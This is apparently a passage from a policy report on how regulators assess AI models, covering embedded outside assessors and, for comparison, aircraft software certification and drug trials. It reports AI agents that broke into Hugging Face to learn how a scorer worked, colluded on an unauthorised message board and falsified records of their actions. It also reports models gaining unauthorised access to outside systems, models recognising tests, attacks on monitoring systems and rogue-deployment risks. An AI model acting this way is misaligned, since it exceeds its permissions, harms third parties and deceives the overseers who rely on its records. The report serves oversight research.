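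Apollo also argues that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than signals in outputs. Santos-Grueiro's experiments give some reason to doubt this. Santos-Grueiro trained open models to try to stop probes from telling, from the activations, which of two conditions a model was in, such as testing or deployment. The probes' signal collapsed for some planted faults, but for others the fault disappeared from the model's behaviour while the probes could still read the condition. Santos-Grueiro favours adding internal checks to behavioural tests but warns that a probe's failure to find anything does not prove a model safe. Anthropic says it never used probe scores directly as a training signal for Mythos 5, and a regulator that relies on internal readings would need the same assurance from every developer.

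More realistic tests could reduce the need for internal readings. Mythos 5 showed the least awareness in audits built from real programming sessions. These audits scored about the same as genuine sessions on the probes, although the translator and the follow-up question still distinguished the two. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations applies the same idea to chatbots. Regulators can also check how recognisable a test is before relying on it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides an open tool that measures this, as well as how well a model recognises tests.

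Making tests more realistic does not always remove suspicion, because some of the situations that worry regulators most, such as a model discovering that another model is plotting against its developer, would look like tests even if they were real. Anthropic points out that a model's behaviour in such a test may be a fair guide if the model would also suspect a test in the real situation, but is misleading if it would not. Anthropic cannot yet tell which is true, and a reliable way of suppressing the model's awareness of being tested would be most valuable in these cases.

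Monitoring after release avoids the problem of artificial tests, and Anthropic reports that its models' behaviour in real use has broadly matched what its tests led it to expect. This is useful evidence about common faults but a poor safeguard against a rare catastrophe, because the regulator would learn of the fault only after it had caused harm. Watching what models do can still change a risk assessment before any catastrophe. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations rather than a reading of the model's activations.

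Apollo's strongest request is for equal access, because the case for it does not depend on the internal tools being reliable. If a developer tells a regulator that suppressing test awareness barely changed its model's behaviour, an independent assessor should be able to repeat the experiment. The regulator could let that assessor choose the irrelevant patterns used as controls, since the result for Mythos 5 depended heavily on them.

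## Case reports: outside assessors inside AI companies

An assessor who only repeats a developer's experiments learns nothing about what the developer did not test. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let some outsiders read internal reports, logs and research data, in some cases at the company's offices. METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, has published several accounts of such work. These accounts show which of its conclusions depended on inside access.

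### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) learned about the attack in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

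OpenAI gave the assessors two main sets of records: more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their raw reasoning. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They had worked out how to produce the data that counts as proof of success, but they believed the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up this check, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

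Wijk and colleagues concluded that stealing the answers was only a secondary motive for the break-in, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. An outsider who saw only the break-in would probably have guessed that it was the main one. Protecting the answers better to prevent a repeat would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

The raw reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and in about 7% of transcripts an agent had falsified the record. The reasoning helped to explain these attempts at concealment. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer,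 whereas someone who had only the altered records could reasonably have suspected that the agents were hiding from OpenAI's staff.

A model's stated reasoning doesn't prove its motive, but OpenAI says it tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, which makes this evidence more reliable. None of the evidence came from weights or activations, and the investigators could not query the internal model that was mainly responsible. The case therefore supports grey-box access, in which assessors see logs and raw reasoning, more than it supports internal inspection.

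Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. That seems right, but the investigators came in after the attack, so they showed only that people working inside a company can explain such an incident, which is easier than preventing one.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. After the investigators questioned how the company had compiled the data, it invited them back twice and gave them fuller records, and they substantially revised their report each time. A regulator that sends assessors in for a single short visit could easily end up with a report that they would substantially revise if they saw fuller records.

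Even the final version has gaps. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and these missed some of the tampering. OpenAI excluded from the scope how the behaviour arose in training, how well its safeguards had worked, and a later compromise of its own systems. It also allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the private one.

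### What the private risk reports changed

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and gives some assessors a fuller internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They used only the internal version of the report and had no access to Anthropic's systems.

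The outside assessors' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

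Jurkovic and colleagues found one of the reasons for Anthropic's conclusion weaker after reading the private version, though they did not reject the conclusion. A regulator also needs to know why a risk is low. If it is low because models have limited capabilities, it will rise as they improve unless something else keeps it down. A regulator that had relied on the monitoring to keep it down would have been overconfident.

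Private figures mattered more in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public version of the report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The private version said this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have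 told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the company's central estimate, but a regulator whose rule takes effect at 2 would want to know how close the estimate was to that threshold.

In an earlier review, in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. In these cases, an assessor got useful evidence by reading a document in full, which takes much less work than inspecting a model.

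### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

METR then tried to measure the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October, and did roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

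The assessors concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

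An outsider could estimate part of this from the scores of released models. Working out the cause is much harder without knowing how many people and how much compute Anthropic used. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That concern is legitimate, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

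METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but not what it shows. A regulator that wants to rely on such an assessment should therefore ask for the unredacted version and have its own experts read it.

### Faults that preparation and attack exposed

Giving an outside assessor inside access can help uncover incidents even before the assessor has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which included the fourth case, from January.

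Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. That result is reassuring, but the company ran the search itself, partly with its own model, and its first search had missed a case.

Assessors can also run behavioural tests on safeguards that customers cannot reach. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year, with similar results. These exercises provided firmer evidence than a document review because the assessors could see whether each attack worked.

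### The terms of access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded assessors "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work on these terms. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should see the sensitive material and report their conclusions.

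OpenAI's agreements followed in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo staff will investigate whether models try to subvert developers' methods for aligning or controlling them, including during training and internal use. The other three assessors are Transluce, METR and Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals.

The table draws on the assessors' own announcements and, for Anthropic, on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

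| | METR at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six METR employees, with access that Anthropic calls ongoing | Six people from Apollo Research for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Scope | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | An agreed area for each assessor; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more |
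| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their findings, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove material in preset categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's pledge, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot breaks the pledge but still welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

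The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter a great deal, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal. Under Transluce's terms, the public might have learned very little about it. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes to that committee.

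Anthropic's new terms are more generous on scope and veto. They are also better than those for the October review, which the company had the right to block but did not. Its power to redact may be wider in practice than "preset categories" suggests. In the November assessment, which METR started before Anthropic announced the new terms, the company could redact any non-public information.

Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, Apollo Research can publicly explain the limits of its work, and METR can disclose whether redactions affected its findings. Regulators should insist on rights like these even when they allow the details to stay secret, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a clean result came from a narrow investigation.

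Either company can end its arrangement fairly easily. OpenAI's pilots have fixed terms, and although Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, the two sides have not settled the details. A month before Anthropic's announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

Assessors who need companies to invite them have a reason to be lenient. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation or for its work on acceleration, which removes one conflict of interest but not this one. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this concern influenced their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

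### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared its embedded assessors to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Both see internal records and talk to staff over a long period, so they can notice things that a bank or developer might leave out of a formal report.

Their legal positions are very different. In the United States, a national bank cannot choose its federal examiners, refuse to admit them or send them away. They may look into all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination can be a crime. If the examiners find an unsafe practice, their agency can fine the bank, remove the managers responsible or order the practice stopped.

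METR cannot compel anyone at Anthropic to answer a question, and it cannot order the company to halt a training run. If Anthropic withheld a document, METR could complain in public but could not force the company to hand it over.

Unlike bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential, METR can publish its findings. But an examiner's agency can act on a confidential report, while METR has to rely on publicity, so redaction weakens METR more than confidentiality weakens a bank regulator.

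Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. That is right if a check must be able to stop the company, but it goes too far if a check includes finding things out, since METR has publicly disputed how Anthropic described its own acceleration.

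The comparison would fit better if assessors answered to a public body with legal powers, as some proposals for inspectors inside AI companies would require. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding, access and independence.

### Few cases, chosen by the companies

Few cases have been published. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that it published between October 2025 and November 2026, along with the two attacks on monitoring systems. The Hugging Face investigation and the assessment of acceleration are two more. OpenAI's embedded assessors had not yet reported when the company announced their work.

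The companies also decided whom to invite and what to show them. A developer with more serious problems might not invite anyone, so the published cases could make the industry look safer than it is. The widest exercise so far, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. It found that their internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running outside the company's control, but could not make them very hard to shut down. The risk may be higher or lower at developers that did not take part.

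These cases also lack a comparison group. Nobody asked a second, equally skilled team to assess the same company from public evidence alone, so it is hard to separate the effect of access from that of METR's skill and the time it spent. The right answer is also unknown, unlike in experiments with planted faults, so the reports cannot provide a detection or false-alarm rate. Assessors are also hard to compare with one another. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that they use inconsistent methods and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights.

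The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same assessors could read the public and private versions side by side. A regulator could routinely test the value of private access by having assessors write down their conclusions from the public evidence before they open the private file, then record each conclusion that changed and the document or log that led them to change it.

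## Aircraft software: why regulators inspect the development process

Aviation regulators have examined manufacturers' internal records for decades, largely because no feasible amount of testing could show that an airliner's software is safe enough. In the United States and Europe, any failure that could destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours.

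The figure comes from accident statistics. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one serious accident from system faults per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this severity and divided the allowance equally among them.

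Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, under this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of ever suffering a particular failure. They consider the target reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems.

### A failure rate too low to test

By the sample-size formula given earlier, a regulator that wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour needs about 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft would still take 34 years, and the evidence would apply only if nobody had changed the software in the meantime.

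In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, examined the ways engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests. One was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In data from one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met an aviation-style target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

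Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two of them agree on. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they are not, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places.

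Testers also can't easily establish that the versions are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, but the versions fail together once in 10 million hours, over 300 times as often as they would if they were independent. A tester who ran them for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test for a comparable target takes about 1.3 years. The exception doesn't cover flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that faster computers have since made very long simulated tests possible. The regulator then has to trust both the simulator and the program that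 checks whether each answer is correct.

Littlewood and Strigini also work out how confident an observer should be after a clean test. For someone who starts with no opinion about the software, the probability that it will run for another s hours, after t hours without a failure, is

t / (t + s)

If software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, that record alone gives it a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without failing, which is far too low for an airliner. An observer can justify much greater confidence only if they had strong grounds for it before the test began. Regulators look for those grounds in how the manufacturer developed the software.

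### What DO-178C requires

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way of meeting their rules. It sets no failure rate for software. It states that one family of prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

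DO-178C sets objectives for how developers plan, write, review and test the software. The number of objectives depends on how bad a failure could be.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Parts of the code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and the separate effect of every condition |
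| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Manufacturers write their own plans for meeting the objectives, much as they would under management-based regulation, but they must also produce detailed evidence about the finished code. They record which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests check it. An inspector can pick a requirement and follow it to the code and the test results, or pick a line of code and ask why it is there. If the line serves no requirement, the manufacturer must remove it, justify it or correct the requirements.

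An "independent" check is done by someone other than the author, but that person may work for the same company. The regulator's staff, or company employees authorised to act for the regulator, review samples of the evidence at several stages of development.

### Testing three conditions

The table's last column describes structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. Developers write tests based on the requirements, then run the tests and use a tool to find any code they missed. A gap may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code serves no purpose.

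For Level A, the measure is called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose some software should allow reverse thrust only if the pilot has selected it (A) and either the aircraft's weight is on its wheels (B) or the wheels are spinning (C):

A and (B or C)

The three conditions have eight possible combinations. The tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, and four tests are enough to do that.

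| Test | A: pilot selected it | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Reverse thrust allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The result changes in each pair, so the condition that differs must have caused the change. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, while testing every combination would take 2^n. For 20 conditions, the minimum is 21 tests instead of more than a million.

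Level B requires only that the decision comes out both ways, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough. If a programmer mistakenly wrote "A and (B or B)", the software would pass both tests but fail test 4, because it never checks whether the wheels are spinning.

The stricter measure can still miss a mistake. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place:

(A and B) or C

This version passes all four tests, and the tests also meet the Level A coverage measure for the faulty code. But the software now allows reverse thrust whenever the wheels are spinning, even if the pilot hasn't selected it. A reviewer who compared the line with the requirement would have a good chance of noticing the error. DO-178C therefore requires both reviews and tests. Measuring coverage combines the two, because seeing what a behavioural test has left out requires access to the code.

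### Does the process make aircraft safer?

Software faults have rarely caused airliner crashes, but it is hard to say how much DO-178C and its predecessors contributed to this record. Airliners also have backup systems and highly trained crews, and investigators study accidents so that manufacturers can correct faults across a fleet. There is also no comparison group, because regulators have not let similar airliners carry passengers with less carefully developed software.

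The record is also too short to confirm the target. The 1,000 aircraft in Littlewood and Strigini's example would need about 900 years to fly 3 billion hours.

There is some direct evidence for individual practices. Dupuy and Leveson (2000) applied modified condition/decision coverage to the control software of a scientific satellite and found important errors that functional tests had missed, though it took about 40% of the testing time. This was only one program, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was still little hard evidence that recommended practices improved the chance of success. Nobody was systematically recording, for example, how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program later turned out to be false.

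A method's past successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method will succeed on its next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if it has succeeded on all n previous projects and the observer had no opinion beforehand. After ten successes, that is about 92%.

They argue that good practice is evidence that a program contains no dangerous fault at all, rather than evidence of a particular failure rate. An example with invented numbers shows how testing and inspection can then support each other. Suppose tests have established, with 95% confidence, that any remaining fault would cause a catastrophe no more than once in 100,000 hours. That would take about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. If inspection also makes the regulator 99% sure that there is no such fault, the overall risk is at most 1% of one in 100,000, or one in 10 million, per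 hour. That is 100 times better than testing alone could show, but still 100 times worse than the target. To reach the target, the regulator would have to be 99.99% sure, which by the formula above would take about 10,000 successful projects in a row.

Some engineers defend the existing approach by arguing that regulators can demand only good practice, because nobody can prove that software meets the target failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini object that regulators then have no way to tell which practices deserve their confidence. Their argument is stronger, though it doesn't mean the practices are useless. DO-178C may well be the best process available, but complying with it doesn't show that a manufacturer's software will fail less than once in a billion hours.

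One solution is to design the system so that it doesn't depend on such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance from 1991 for nuclear plants, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower risk had to have separate safety mechanisms.

### How inspection failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

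Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. MCAS was doing what its requirements specified, so checking the code against those requirements would not have revealed the danger.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The first version acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS could act again.

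Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counter it. The rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, but they can allow one to cause a major one, so the rating made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had checked this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that would set MCAS off, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column and the conflicting speed and altitude warnings that the crews had in both accidents. The safety assessment relied on the result of this test, which was much easier than the real emergency.

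Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. In 2020, the majority staff of the House of Representatives transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012, and had described the outcome as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share the simulator result with the FAA.

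The FAA depended on Boeing for much of the inspection. It had authorised about 1,500 Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. An international panel convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that separate groups within the agency had received fragments of information about MCAS, so the FAA knew too little to judge Boeing's work independently. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but that key certification engineers did not.

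Solving this problem probably required someone with enough authority and expertise to ask whether pilots would react as Boeing assumed, not just more documents. The FAA was also slow to act on evidence it already had. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

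Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings on critical design features, it must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind those features. It also approves the individual employees who act on its behalf. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once per event, and pilots can overpower it.

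It is less clear whether employees now feel free to report problems. An expert panel created by the same law found in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against the unit's members. In September 2025, the FAA partly restored another power it had taken from Boeing, letting it issue final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks.

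### Machine learning in the cockpit

Machine learning undermines some of the main checks in DO-178C. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) that nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. Structural coverage also becomes meaningless, because every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree and a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. The FAA also warns, on its machine-learning research page *Technical Discipline*, that regulators cannot rely on traditional design assurance for such systems.

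EASA's approach, called "learning assurance", moves much of the inspection from the code to the data and the training. Applicants must show that their data are accurate and represent the conditions in which the system will operate. They test the model on separate data, estimate how much worse it might do on new inputs, and check how it reacts to small disturbances. They also record which data and training run produced each version of the model. Developers train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on an aircraft's hardware, so they must show that the conversion has not made its behaviour worse.

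None of this explains what the individual weights do. Where engineers can't fully understand a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept machine learning only in components below Levels A and B, and only if the developer has trained the model in advance on labelled examples.

EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that also explores operations with no human present and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Consultation on the draft closed in August.

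The FAA has started with individual applications instead of general rules. Its first notable case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network and its operating limits, documented the training data and process, and supplied test results. The FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy its existing rules. But this was an easy case, because the function is Level D, the pilot can ignore the advice, and the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which presumably gave testers correct answers to compare against. Cofer, one of the three engineers who describe the case, works for Collins.

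A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American body SAE International is writing ED-324, also called ARP6983, an international standard for machine learning in aircraft. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) define the unit to be assured as one or more models together with the data processing they need. This definition should prevent a developer from validating a model while overlooking a fault in the software that prepares its inputs. The committee planned to publish in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still lists the standard as under development. The first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for software whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

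The FAA worries that the draft emphasises the development process too much and evaluation of the finished model too little. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and then to show that the model installed on the aircraft meets them. This gives behavioural evidence a larger role, because much of the traditional inspection is no longer possible. But the limits on testing that Butler and Finelli described still apply to software that needs one-in-a-billion reliability, which is a good reason to keep machine learning out of the most critical functions for now.

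A regulator's abilities also limit what it can approve. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts someone else should assess. Because of what happened with the 737 MAX, a regulator should settle these questions before it delegates any of the work.

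Engineers may also be able to limit the harm from a model they don't fully understand. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, examines run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor checks a system during operation and switches control to a backup if the system approaches an unsafe state. If the monitor and backup are simple conventional programs, inspectors can check them line by line under DO-178C. But engineers must specify in advance what counts as unsafe, which is much easier for an aircraft's altitude than for a chatbot's advice.

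## Medicines: why regulators rely on trials and inspect factories

Aircraft engineers can usually explain how conventional software works, but they cannot test it for long enough to show that it is safe. By contrast, a trial in a few thousand patients can often show whether a medicine works, even if the drug company does not know how it works, because a useful medicine changes the outcome for a measurable share of the people who take it.

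The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug whose mechanism nobody understands, because federal law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug is effective, meaning evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, but not an explanation of how it works. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers are still unsure how it stabilises mood. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. A labelling rule for older drugs in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires a manufacturer that doesn't know a drug's mode of action to say so on the label.

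### Laboratory tests and human trials

A company first studies a drug in the laboratory and in animals, mainly to find out how the body absorbs it and what dose is poisonous. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA these results, its manufacturing details and its plans for the trials. The agency has 30 days to review them and can stop the trials from starting. The table gives typical figures from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research.

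| Stage | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Study side effects and look for signs of benefit | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works | 25 to 30% |
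| Phase 4, after approval | Several thousand patients | Varies | Find rare or delayed harms | Not applicable |

Multiplying these rates suggests that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through phase 3. Other estimates are closer to 10, partly because they put the phase 3 success rate at about half. Nearly all the drugs that failed had looked promising in the laboratory, and many had a convincing explanation of how they would work. A regulator that relied on that evidence alone would mostly approve drugs that don't work.

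Trials are expensive. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial, a large trial on which an approval depends. They put the average time to bring a drug to market at well over seven years.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or an existing treatment. The groups should then be similar in age, severity of illness and everything else, including causes of recovery that nobody has thought of. If the groups are large enough and one does much better, the drug is the most likely reason. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who received what, so their hopes cannot affect the results.

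Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing among 3,000 patients. Harms can also take longer to appear than a trial lasts. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. Because trials can miss harms, the FDA collects reports of suspected side effects for as long as a drug is on sale.

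### Knowing the mechanism can reduce the number of trials

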